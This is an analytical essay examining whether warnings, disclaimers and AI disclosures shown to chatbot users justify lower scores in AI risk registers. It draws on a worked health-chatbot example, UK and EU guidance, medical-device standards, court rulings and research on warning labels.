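# Do Warnings and Disclaimers Reduce Risk? The Evidence for Scoring Them in AI Risk Registers

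## Risk registers and the claim a lower score makes

Organisations that offer AI systems to the public usually keep a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its score, the measures against it and the person responsible for it. One common measure is a message to users, such as a line under the chat window warning that AI can make mistakes, or a banner telling people that they are talking to a machine. The team that runs the system then lowers the risk's score. Such messages cost almost nothing to add, and some organisations must add them. The score represents how often people come to harm and how badly, so whether a message justifies a lower score is an empirical question.

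### How a register scores a risk

The risk register template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, has twelve columns. They hold a description of the risk, its likelihood, its impact, a rating that combines the two, the response, the cost of the response, the owner and some administrative details. The UK government asks for much the same in its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them to get a score from 1 to 25. An impact of 1 is negligible, such as a financial loss under £10,000, and an impact of 5 is catastrophic, such as a loss above £1 million. Each likelihood score covers a range of frequencies.

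Many registers score the same risk twice. Inherent risk is the risk if the organisation did nothing about it, and residual risk is what remains once the mitigations are in place. A mitigation's credit is the part of the difference between the two scores that a team attributes to it. NIST prefers to start from "current" risk, reasoning that most organisations have already taken some action.

In NIST's example, a fictional Agency X may miss its programme targets because its partners lack capacity. Impact and likelihood are both high, but likelihood drops to medium after the agency sets up technical assistance for the partners. Three of the four risks drop by this one step in likelihood, while the fourth, contract fraud, stays at medium after the agency introduces monitoring procedures. The table has columns for the response and the owner, but none for evidence that the response worked. NIST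 does suggest a separate "risk detail record" for assumptions and results, where a team could put such evidence.

The residual score matters because people use it to make decisions. Under the UK toolkit, a team compares each risk with the organisation's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take) and chooses treatments to bring the risk within that limit. Under *11. Internal review and next steps*, part of the Australian government's framework for assessing AI projects, agencies consider the recommendations of any external review and then decide whether to accept the residual risk and proceed. An unjustified reduction in the score can therefore lead an organisation to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

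### Notices and reliance

From here on, "notice" means any message to users about a system's risks or nature. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for questions about public services, has most kinds of notice.

A *warning* names a hazard and, at its best, tells the user what to do about it. Under the heading "Double-check your answers", *About GOV.UK Chat* begins "AI tools can sometimes make mistakes", explains that they can hallucinate, or state false information with confidence, and directs users to the links that come with each answer so they can check it. A *disclaimer* limits what the provider vouches for. The "Disclaimer" section of the *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* begins with the same sentence, but then says that some answers may be unreliable or offensive.

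An *AI disclosure* tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one made the content they are seeing. For example, GOV.UK Chat discloses in its terms that it "uses artificial intelligence (AI) to generate answers". A *consent banner* asks the user to agree to something, usually with a click, before continuing. The closest wording in GOV.UK Chat's terms is "You agree not to put personal data into GOV.UK Chat", which also asks for agreement but is a clause rather than a banner.

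All four kinds reach the user, and the user's behaviour is what matters for the register. Reliance means acting on a system's output, such as taking a dose that a chatbot suggested. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, so a person can distrust a chatbot and still do what it recommends. Over-reliance is following wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting correct output, and appropriate reliance avoids both. Automation bias is the tendency to let automation replace one's own checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it fails to flag.

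A notice that answers may be wrong can reduce harm only by stopping some users from following wrong answers, because it doesn't change the answers themselves.

### A health chatbot in band 2

Suppose a health-information chatbot gives wrong advice in 400 of every 10,000 consultations, and users act on half of that advice. If each time counts as one harmful act, there are 200 harmful acts per 10,000 consultations.

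The UK toolkit's likelihood bands are awkward for a service like this because they give the probability that a risk occurs at all. A single consultation carries a 2% chance of a harmful act, which the toolkit would class as "rare". Over about 80 consultations, the chance of at least one harmful act passes 80%, which it would class as "almost certain". The chatbot's team therefore uses frequency bands, each ten times as high as the one below, and puts a figure on the border between two bands in the lower one.

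| Likelihood score | UK toolkit: chance that the risk occurs | Health chatbot: harmful acts per 10,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under 1 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 5 | over 80% | over 1,000 |

Two hundred harmful acts fall in likelihood band 4. The team also rates the impact at 4, so the score is 16. The team then adds "AI can make mistakes" under the text box, lowers the likelihood to band 2, leaves the impact at 4 and records a new score of 8.

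Moving the likelihood score from 4 to 2 halves the risk score, from 16 to 8. Because band 2 stops at 10 harmful acts per 10,000, the team is claiming that one sentence on a screen cut harmful acts from 200 to 10 or fewer, a drop of at least 95%. The size of the claimed drop depends on the bands. On the UK toolkit's scale, the same move would mean a drop of at least 60%, which is still a large effect for one sentence. A manager who sees only 16 and 8, or the colours that go with them, can't see either percentage. In a draft template for generative AI projects hosted by Nikhef, a Dutch research institute, 16 is "Critical" and 8 is "Medium", so the chatbot would skip the level called "High".

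The chatbot still gives 400 wrong answers. For the lower score to be right, the number that users act on must fall from 200 to at most 10, or one in forty. So at least 190 people who would have followed bad advice have to notice the disclaimer, take it seriously and do something different.

Users also have to do this without knowing which answers are wrong, since the same sentence appears under all 10,000. If they became warier of everything and followed only one answer in forty, right or wrong, the register entry would be correct. But they would act on only 240 of the 9,600 correct answers, and the service would be close to useless. For the reduction to be real and the chatbot to remain worth running, the sentence has to make users check the answers, and their checks have to catch nearly all of the errors.

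The entry therefore depends on what the same users would have done without the notice, which the register has no column for. Comparing the months before and after the change doesn't show this, because the team may have updated the model in between, or the service may have attracted more cautious users. The starting figure can also mislead. If the 200 came from the logs of a service that already showed the sentence, then 200 is the residual figure, and the team has credited the notice with a reduction that the baseline already included. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the notice in the same consultation, so the team has to compare similar groups of users, one that sees the notice and one that doesn't.

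### What the guidance and the catalogues offer as support

Published entries seldom estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, judging by one of the more careful ones. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025 by the UK's technology department, lists a "Risk of Inaccurate Responses" with no score and no such estimate. The mitigations are automated and manual testing of the answers, the improvements that followed, and telling all users that answers may be inaccurate and should be checked, with links and a reminder beside each answer. Testing and improvement reduce the number of wrong answers, while the reminder can only change what people do with the wrong answers that remain. In the record's field for human review, the team writes that it encourages users to check the linked pages, so the review is left to users.

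An earlier post by the team, *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), presents those links as one way of "minimising the impact of hallucination on users". The links may do this, but it depends on how many users open them before acting, and the 2025 record does not give that figure. Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* gives some reason for doubt, reporting that some users in an early trial underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

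None of this is a reason to leave the notices out. The UK government's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* requires teams to make sure chatbot users understand that the answers do not come from a human and might not be accurate. A notice on a screen may or may not achieve that understanding, and even a required notice may have no effect on behaviour.

*The Orange Book*, the UK government's general guidance on risk, sets a stricter standard than the typical register. Departments should specify the benefits they expect from a treatment and the indicators they will track when they choose it. After putting a control in place, they should assess how well it works, and only then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance cautions that even a carefully designed control "might not produce the intended or expected outcomes" and can introduce new risks. The health chatbot's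 team added the sentence and recorded the 8 without assessing whether the sentence worked.

A team in that position might look for support in a catalogue of mitigations. The best candidate is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's, whose public page is titled *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues describe how they built it in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025). They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and similar documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 subcategories. Measures that help users recognise when they are dealing with AI belong to "user rights and recourse", which has 19 entries from five of the documents.

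An entry in the catalogue shows that somebody proposed a measure as a way to reduce risk, not that it works. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", and they included only items that fitted. That definition is easy to misread as a finding, but their material was documents that propose measures, not trials of those measures. They state that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how mitigations interact, and that the number of times a measure appears need not reflect its importance or how widely organisations use it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the same work, adds that many entries do not specify which risk they address. For those entries, it makes no sense to ask how large the reduction is, because there is no starting risk to compare it with.

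Studies of real incidents do not establish whether mitigations work either. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, started from 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, found explicit mitigation actions in 6,893 of them and used these to extend the MIT taxonomy. About 40% of the labels they assigned were for kinds of response that the original taxonomy lacked. This is useful evidence of what organisations do after an incident, but not that their response made the next one less likely. One of the four new mitigation categories is "Avoidance & Denial", which shows that the taxonomy includes responses whether or not they reduce risk.

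The closest match to the health chatbot's entry is in the UK toolkit. As one treatment for poor accuracy, the government suggests telling users about the system's limitations, and that they use the outputs at their own risk and are responsible for verifying them. It describes its list of treatments as illustrative and without context, and gives no effect sizes, but it does put each treatment into a category. It classes adversarial testing and user training as "limitation", which means acting to keep the risk within an acceptable range. It classes the notice as "transference", which means shifting some or all of the liability and responsibility to a third party. On that reading, the sentence under the text box could change who is responsible for the 200 harmful acts without preventing any of them.

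## Reducing risk, disclosing it and shifting responsibility

A notice can prevent harm by getting users to act differently, disclose risk by telling them what may still go wrong, or move liability, which the UK toolkit calls "transference". An organisation may want all three, but only preventing harm can justify a lower likelihood score.

Suppose the health chatbot sometimes gives doses for children that are too high. The warning "Ask a pharmacist before giving a child any medicine" could prevent an overdose. "Some of the doses in our answers are wrong" discloses the risk, but parents still have to work out what to do. "You are responsible for how you use these answers" shifts responsibility to parents but gives them no information about doses.

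Disclosure is worth having even if it prevents no harm, because it lets people decide whether to use the service at all. That choice can also reduce harm, depending on who leaves. Suppose the people behind 1,000 of the 10,000 consultations read that answers may be wrong and leave. If they were typical users, harmful acts fall from 200 to 180, but the rate, which the team's likelihood bands measure, stays at 200 per 10,000 consultations. If they were careful users who would have checked every answer anyway, all 200 harmful acts remain, spread over 9,000 consultations, and the rate rises to about 222 per 10,000.

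### Whose risk the register counts

Shifting responsibility is the easiest of these effects to mistake for a reduction in risk, because it can reduce the organisation's own risk. If 2 of the 200 harmful acts would lead to successful claims of £20,000 each, a disclaimer that defeats one of those claims saves the organisation £20,000. It doesn't help any of the 200 users, and it leaves one of them £20,000 worse off.

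An entry called "inaccurate answers" could refer to either the users' losses or the organisation's, and a team that measures impact partly in pounds can switch between the two without noticing. The chatbot's team would do better with two entries, one for users acting on wrong advice and one for the organisation paying compensation. The disclaimer might lower the score for compensation, depending on how the courts treat it, but the score for users stays at 16.

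People may take more care with money when they know that they will bear the loss. But with health advice, users already bear most of the loss, since someone who takes the wrong dose falls ill whoever pays for it. The provider, unlike users, can test the answers and fix them, but it has less reason to do so if it no longer pays for errors.

Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) comes from the team behind Assist, a generative AI tool for UK government communicators. The team classes disclaimers, fair use policies and terms and conditions as ways to assign ownership of risk to users. One example is a condition users must accept: "I will check my outputs before using them". The team calls these "may contain nuts" approaches and considers them valuable but unlikely to work alone, partly because few people read them.

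This is the judgement of a team that has run such a tool, and the toolkit has no figures for how many Assist users read or follow the terms. Its list of obstacles is still useful because it goes beyond low readership. Some users read the policy once and forgot it. Others use the tool to save time and don't want to spend that time checking its answers, or wouldn't recognise a biased answer if they checked. A larger font might get more people to read the terms, but it wouldn't give them more time or expertise. Government Communications advises teams to give users concrete instructions on whether and how they can avoid each harm.

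### The dispute over medical-device warnings

Makers of medical devices have already debated whether warnings reduce risk, in more detail than anyone has for AI. They follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which lists "information for safety" as one way to control a risk, after safer design and protective measures. In 2010 the European Commission formally objected to using this and several other standards to comply with EU law. The 2012 European edition left the standard's requirements unchanged but added annexes on seven points where the standard appeared to depart from the EU's device directives.

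BSI's *Medical devices* (2012), the British edition of the standard, states in point seven of its annex that makers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction" to information given to users. The annex's reasoning is that the standard's definition of residual risk counts information as one of the controls, while the main directive requires makers to inform users about residual risks, so this information does not reduce the residual risk any further.

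The conclusion is broader than the argument for it. A notice that describes the risk left after every control can't also be one of the controls. But an instruction to unplug a device before opening it describes an action, and a duty to disclose residual risks doesn't imply that such instructions fail. Point seven is also hard to reconcile with point five, where the drafters tell makers to apply every type of control unless the extra ones don't improve safety. Under both points, a maker would have to include an instruction because it improved safety, and then record no improvement.

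One argument for this rule is that a maker who gets no credit for a label has no reason to choose one over a safer design. The drafters did not make this argument, though, and the file would overstate the risk whenever an instruction did work.

Notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before makers can sell them in the EU, proposed a narrower reading in Team-NB's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They used a distinction from ISO's *Medical devices* (2013), a guide to the standard. "Information for safety" tells users what to do or avoid to prevent a hazardous situation. "Disclosure of residual risk" tells them what risk remains after all the controls. Under the consensus paper, a maker may count an instruction as a control and document its effect, but may not claim that disclosing a residual risk makes harm less likely. The paper tells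 auditors to ask whether the maker has demonstrated that the information for safety is effective.

The Commission had not accepted this paper, and the working group included industry associations, whose members stood to gain from a looser rule. But BSI, a stricter body that assesses devices as well as publishing standards, came to a similar view. One question in its *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) was based on the premise that BSI had always denied that information reduces risk. BSI replied that warnings on labels cannot reduce residual risk, but that information on using a device properly may make use errors less likely. It wanted makers to justify any such claim and use it with caution, and said that information may not be sufficient as the only control.

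The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, illustrates the difference with electric shocks. Every mains-powered device carries some risk of shock, even if it meets all the technical requirements, and the maker has to disclose that risk. This disclosure may help a buyer decide whether to use the device, but it can't prevent a shock from a faulty one. An instruction telling technicians to unplug the device before opening it prevents shocks if they follow it. The maker has to prove that the instruction works, usually with usability tests.

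Current EU law fits this reading better than the annex did. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, as reproduced in Advisera's *General safety and performance requirements*, includes information for safety among the ways to reduce risk. A separate sentence then requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. The 2012 edition of the standard is also out of date. According to BSI, the EU now recognises the 2019 edition, with a 2021 amendment, for the regulation. The guidance in ISO (2020) still separates information for safety from information about residual risks.

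### Three notices

The device rule is easy to apply to an AI register. A statement of remaining risk gets no credit for reducing risk, and an instruction gets as much credit as the evidence supports.

"AI can make mistakes" is a statement of remaining risk that names no particular hazard or action. Some users may infer that they should check the AI's answers. If an experiment found that they did check, it would be reasonable to credit the disclaimer with the measured effect, although this is slightly more generous than the notified bodies' rule. Without such a result, the disclaimer gets no credit, and the health chatbot's score goes back from 8 to 16.

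"Check doses with a pharmacist" is an instruction that most people can follow, and a pharmacist has the expertise to spot an error. However, it can only affect harm from wrong doses. Suppose that 60 of the 200 harmful acts involve doses, and that pharmacists catch every error they are asked about. If a third of the users involved ask a pharmacist, the total falls to 180. If all of them ask, it falls to 140. Both figures are still in likelihood band 4, so the score would stay at 16 even if the instruction worked perfectly. Preventing 60 harmful acts would still easily justify adding a line of text, and the team can record the effect beside the score.

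"Do not enter patient names" is also an instruction, but for clinic staff who use the chatbot. It could reduce a privacy risk, and the team could check by counting the names staff enter with and without it. It does not reduce the risk of wrong advice, so it should get no credit for that risk. Beside the text box, it reminds staff when they might type a name, but as a promise in the terms of use, like the one in GOV.UK Chat's terms not to enter personal data, it mainly determines who is at fault afterwards.

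### Safer design before information

EU medical device law ranks instructions last among risk controls, even when they work. Under the Medical Device Regulation, makers must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. For risks they can't eliminate, they must then add protective measures where appropriate, including alarms if necessary. Finally, they must provide safety information and any training users need. Makers can't stop after the design stage or skip the safety information.

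If the chatbot's developers restricted it to doses from approved medicine leaflets, users would be safer whether or not they read anything. A protective measure, such as a filter that intercepts questions about doses and connects the user to a pharmacist, requires little of users but can miss questions. A notice depends on every user reading it, remembering it and acting on it.

The numbers also support putting design first. If better design cut the wrong answers from 400 to 100, and users still acted on half of them, harmful acts would fall from 200 to 50, which is band 3. To reach band 2, a notice would then have to stop 40 of the remaining 50. The order is only a rule about where to look first, though, and a good instruction could still prevent more harm than a bad filter.

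Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act sets out nearly the same order for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they then add mitigation and control measures for the risks they cannot eliminate. Finally, they give information, and training where appropriate, to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Instructions to a hospital for running a chatbot would count, but a line shown to patients under the text box would not. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI comes from Article 50.

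A health chatbot that offers only general information may not be high-risk, in which case Article 9 would not cover it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 9's duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a team needs to check the current consolidated text to know which date applies.

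### Disclaimers in court

If a disclaimer is meant to shift responsibility, court rulings are the natural evidence of whether it does. So far, the rulings are mixed.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a grieving customer named Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

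The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

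The decision is weaker evidence about disclaimers than it may appear, because the tribunal did not discuss any warning on the chatbot. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced the relevant ones, so a better-prepared defence might fare differently. The case does give one example of a user who relied on a wrong answer even though it linked to the correct page. GOV.UK Chat's answers also come with links.

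OpenAI did better in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which it won in a court in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's finding that a reasonable user in Riehl's position, after repeated disclaimers, would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. The judge also counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors, which helped to show that it had not acted with "actual malice", the fault standard for public figures.

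The disclaimers helped OpenAI in court, but it is much less clear whether they made Riehl doubt the answer. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he had the real complaint to compare with the summary. He established within about ninety minutes that the claim was untrue. Few users of a health chatbot have both that kind of experience and an original document to check the answer against.

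Walters also lost because he had not shown fault and because he had no recoverable damages, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers this much weight as people's trust in AI grows. If more users believe the answers despite the warnings, courts will find it harder to hold that no reasonable user would do so.

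A German court has since reached the opposite conclusion in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries in its search results (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). One overview had associated a publishing house with scams and "subscription traps". Parts of the text carried links to sources, and a menu opened a box with further explanation. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court held that the overview was Google's own content and ordered it to stop making most of the claims at issue, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to the headnotes in the official German text, LG München I (2026), Google could not use the liability exemptions for hosts and search engines.

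Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found that a disclaimer telling users to verify the overview was not enough to protect Google. The ruling may still change because it is an interim injunction, as Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, and Google announced that it would appeal.

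The publisher in Munich was not the person reading the overview. It never agreed to any terms and couldn't protect itself by being careful. The same is true of a child whose parent asks the health chatbot for a dose. A change to the output did help the publisher. After it complained, searches began to return a different overview, which told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. That corrected the answer for everyone who saw the new version, including people who never read disclaimers.

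The Georgia and Munich cases differ in their facts as well as their country. Walters complained about an answer shown to one sceptical reader, while the Munich publisher wanted to stop a summary that anyone searching for the publisher might see. Still, a provider that shows the same disclaimer in both places could face quite different legal risks, so its register may need a separate compensation score for each place. Neither ruling is a reason to lower the score for users who act on wrong answers.

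## Evidence from warning labels, browser warnings and consent banners

Researchers were testing warnings on cigarette packs, household products and web browsers long before chatbots carried them. Some of these warnings changed behaviour, and a few stopped most of the behaviour they targeted. Others had no measurable effect. The health chatbot's team can learn from these results how large an effect is plausible and what kind of notice produces it, but not how much effect its own disclaimer has.

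### From notice to action

For a notice to prevent harm, a user has to see it, understand it, believe that it applies and act on it. These four steps are a short version of the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) describe in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*. In the full model, a source sends a message through a channel, such as a label or a screen. The message must then pass through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it can affect behaviour. *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, a guide to risk communication, reproduces a later version that divides attention into two steps, because a notice has to attract attention and then hold it.

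The chatbot's notice could fail at any step. One parent never looks below the text box, where the notice appears. Another reads "AI can make mistakes" and thinks of spelling mistakes. A third understands the notice but assumes it applies only to difficult questions, and that a dose for a child's fever is an easy one. A fourth accepts that the dose may be wrong but uses it anyway, because it is eleven at night and the pharmacy is closed.

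Suppose that 200 different people are behind the 200 harmful acts, and that they get through the four steps in these invented shares:

| Step | Share who pass it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 200 |
| See the notice | 60% | 120 |
| Understand it | 70% | 84 |
| Believe that it applies to this answer | 50% | 42 |
| Act on it and avoid the harm | 40% | about 17 |

The notice prevents about 8% of the harmful acts (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084). About 183 remain, which is still likelihood band 4. None of the four shares is especially low, but their product is. If all four shares were equal, each would have to be about 98.7% to prevent the 95% of harmful acts that the team's register entry implies. Even reaching band 3, which means preventing half of the harmful acts, would require about 84% at each step.

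A team with only one measurement can still use this reasoning, because the notice can't prevent a larger share of the harmful acts than the smallest share in the table. If only 40% of the people who reach the last step check the dose, at least 120 harmful acts remain, whatever happens at the first three steps.

Multiplying works here because each share is a share of the people who passed the previous step. A team is more likely to have separate figures for all users, perhaps from one survey in which 60% remembered the notice and another in which 70% could explain it. If 60%, 70%, 50% and 40% were all shares of the whole group, the share who passed every step could be anything from 0% to 40%. It would be 40% if everyone willing to check also passed the other steps, and 0% if the people willing to check were exactly the ones who never saw the notice. Multiplying such figures assumes that the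 steps are unrelated, which is unlikely.

The shares also have to describe the 200 rather than all users. Users who read notices carefully are probably more likely to check a dose without being told, which would leave few of them among the 200. A survey of all users could therefore make the notice look more effective than it is.

The model can also underestimate a warning's effect, because people sometimes skip a step. In some of the experiments below, people behaved more safely without understanding the danger any better or taking it any more seriously. The model is more useful for judging whether a claimed risk reduction is plausible than for predicting a particular notice's effect.

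### Cigarettes and other products

The evidence on cigarette warnings is unusually good because researchers can randomly assign smokers to different pack labels and then ask what they did. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, did this for four weeks with 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California. The smokers brought their cigarettes to weekly visits, where staff labeled the packs. One group got pictures of the harms of smoking, with a text warning, across the top half of the front and back. The other got one of the existing US text warnings on the side.

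Of the smokers whose cigarette packs carried picture warnings, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those whose packs had text-only warnings. At the end of the study, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week.

A register records how often people do the risky thing, so it helps to count the smokers who did not try to quit or did not succeed. The share who made no attempt to quit fell from 66% to 60%, a relative drop of about 9%, and the share who had smoked in the final week fell from 96.2% to 94.3%, a relative drop of about 2%. Brewer and colleagues point out that a policy with a small effect on each person can have a large effect across a population, which is a good reason to print the pictures. But neither drop is nearly large enough to move a risk by one of the chatbot's likelihood bands.

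Both groups in this trial had a warning, so the trial measured the benefit of adding large pictures. It did not test whether the small text on the side had any effect compared with a blank pack, and that text is much more like "AI can make mistakes" than the large pictures are. The quit attempts were also self-reported by people who knew that the study was about labels.

In a longer trial, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021), researchers spent three months following daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic labels made the packs less appealing and led smokers to think more about quitting, but they did not affect how many people quit or how much they smoked. This result would be consistent with the shorter trial's if the pictures mainly prompted people who were already close to trying to quit. If chatbot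 notices work in the same way, they will mostly influence users who already doubt the answer. The trial also shows the risk of measuring thoughts instead of actions, since a survey of smokers' thoughts about quitting would have made these labels look successful.

Outcomes are harder to dispute when researchers measure them physically. In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) asked 100 young waterpipe smokers to smoke freely in two 45-minute sessions, one with warnings on the device and one without. With the warnings, they puffed less and inhaled less of the toxic smoke. The result supports putting a warning where people will see it as they act, but two sessions are too few to show whether the effect lasts.

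Much of the other recent work does not extend to behaviour. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes what its lead researcher calls the first meta-analysis of warnings on e-cigarette packages and advertising. The benefits it reports are in what people wanted and intended to do.

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi and colleagues, 2017) combined 243 effect sizes from 66 articles covering products in general. It expressed the effects as correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would mean it fully determined the outcome.

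| Effect of the label on | Labels urging people to cut down or stop | Labels on how to use a product safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The figures for cutting down or stopping roughly fit the C-HIP model, with smaller effects at the later steps. The figures for safe use do not, because the effect on behaviour is larger than the effect on judgement. This may be because people will follow an easy instruction, such as wearing gloves, without changing their minds about how dangerous the product is. An earlier set of meta-analyses by Argo and Main (2004) also found that compliance depends on how difficult or inconvenient it is. Giving up cigarettes is much harder than putting on gloves, and phoning a pharmacist is somewhere in between.

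These correlations can be roughly converted into the chatbot's terms. Take two equal groups of users, one with a label and one without, and let *p*₀ be the share of wrong answers that users follow without the label, *p*₁ the share with it, and *m* the average of the two. Then the correlation is

*r* = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (2√(*m*(1 − *m*))).

Users currently act on half of the wrong answers, so *p*₀ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.18, users with the label act on about 32% of wrong answers, which is about 129 harmful acts out of 400 wrong answers. If the correlation is 0.39, they act on about 14%, which is about 55 harmful acts.

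Fifty-five is in band 3, so a notice that worked as well as the average safe-use label would justify lowering the likelihood by one band, not the two that the team claimed. The chatbot's sentence probably works less well than that because, unlike a safe-use label, it contains no instruction.

### Labels on false posts

A fact-check label is more specific than most product warnings, because it appears on a post that a fact-checker has judged false or misleading. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people. They randomly assigned participants to see news posts either without labels or with labels on most of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

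The labels had a smaller effect among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, but they still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% in that group. In C-HIP terms, distrust of the source weakened the message without blocking it. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a research summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, offers several explanations, including that people may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it, and that the label may prompt them to look for other signs that the headline is false.

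The summary describes this as a gap between attitudes and "actual behavior", which is too strong because the experiments measured intentions to share, not actual sharing. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines in ten of the experiments and stated how likely they were to share them in the other eleven.

Social media platforms do have data on real sharing. Meta reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share false content decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024) by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. But some of these users would have changed their minds anyway, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how many.

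If the reduction of about a quarter in the experiments carried over to real behaviour, it would cut the health chatbot's harmful acts from 200 to about 150, which is still in band 4. The team could not easily achieve that reduction, because they would have to label the wrong answers specifically. If they could identify those answers, they would do better to correct or withhold them.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) tested ads that reminded people to think about accuracy without referring to any particular claim, which makes them a closer match for a sentence under every answer. One randomised trial covered 33 million Facebook users and another covered about 76,000 Twitter users. Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the reminder reduced the probability of sharing more in the following hour by 2.6%. On Twitter,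 three reminders a day for more than a week reduced it by 3.7% to 6.3% among similar users.

These effects are small, but researchers measured them in real behaviour and against a control group. A platform with billions of posts might reasonably pay for them. If the chatbot's sentence worked as well as the Facebook reminder, it would prevent about 5 of the 200 harmful acts.

The contrast with fact-check labels is suggestive, but wording doesn't explain all of the difference between 25% and 3%, because one set of studies measured intentions and the other measured sharing. Martel and Rand's review of earlier research, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), also concludes that the size of the benefit depends on how platforms implement the labels and which content they label.

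### Browser warnings

Web browsers provide the strongest case that a warning can work. When a user tries to open a site that is on a list of dangerous ones, the browser can show a full-page warning in its place. The user then has to leave or click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Chrome and Firefox to count what people did after more than 25 million warnings. These are the shares that users clicked through:

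| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the connection may not be private) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The study had no group without warnings, but the comparison is fairly easy to infer here because the page would otherwise have loaded. Firefox's malware warning therefore stopped about 93% of attempted visits, close to the 95% that the chatbot's team claimed for its sentence, so a reduction of that size is possible.

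The malware warning is very different, though. It blocks the page until the user decides whether to continue, and leaving is easy. It also appears only when the browser has a specific reason to think a site is dangerous, and Akhawe and Felt describe the number of false alarms as negligible. By contrast, 96% of the chatbot's answers contain no error for a cautious user to find.

SSL warnings are less reliable than malware warnings, because a badly configured server can trigger one when nobody is attacking the connection. This may be part of why people clicked through them more often in both Chrome and Firefox. The difference in click-through rates between the two browsers is harder to interpret, because Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites with no option to continue, so its rate excludes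 cases where users might have been careful.

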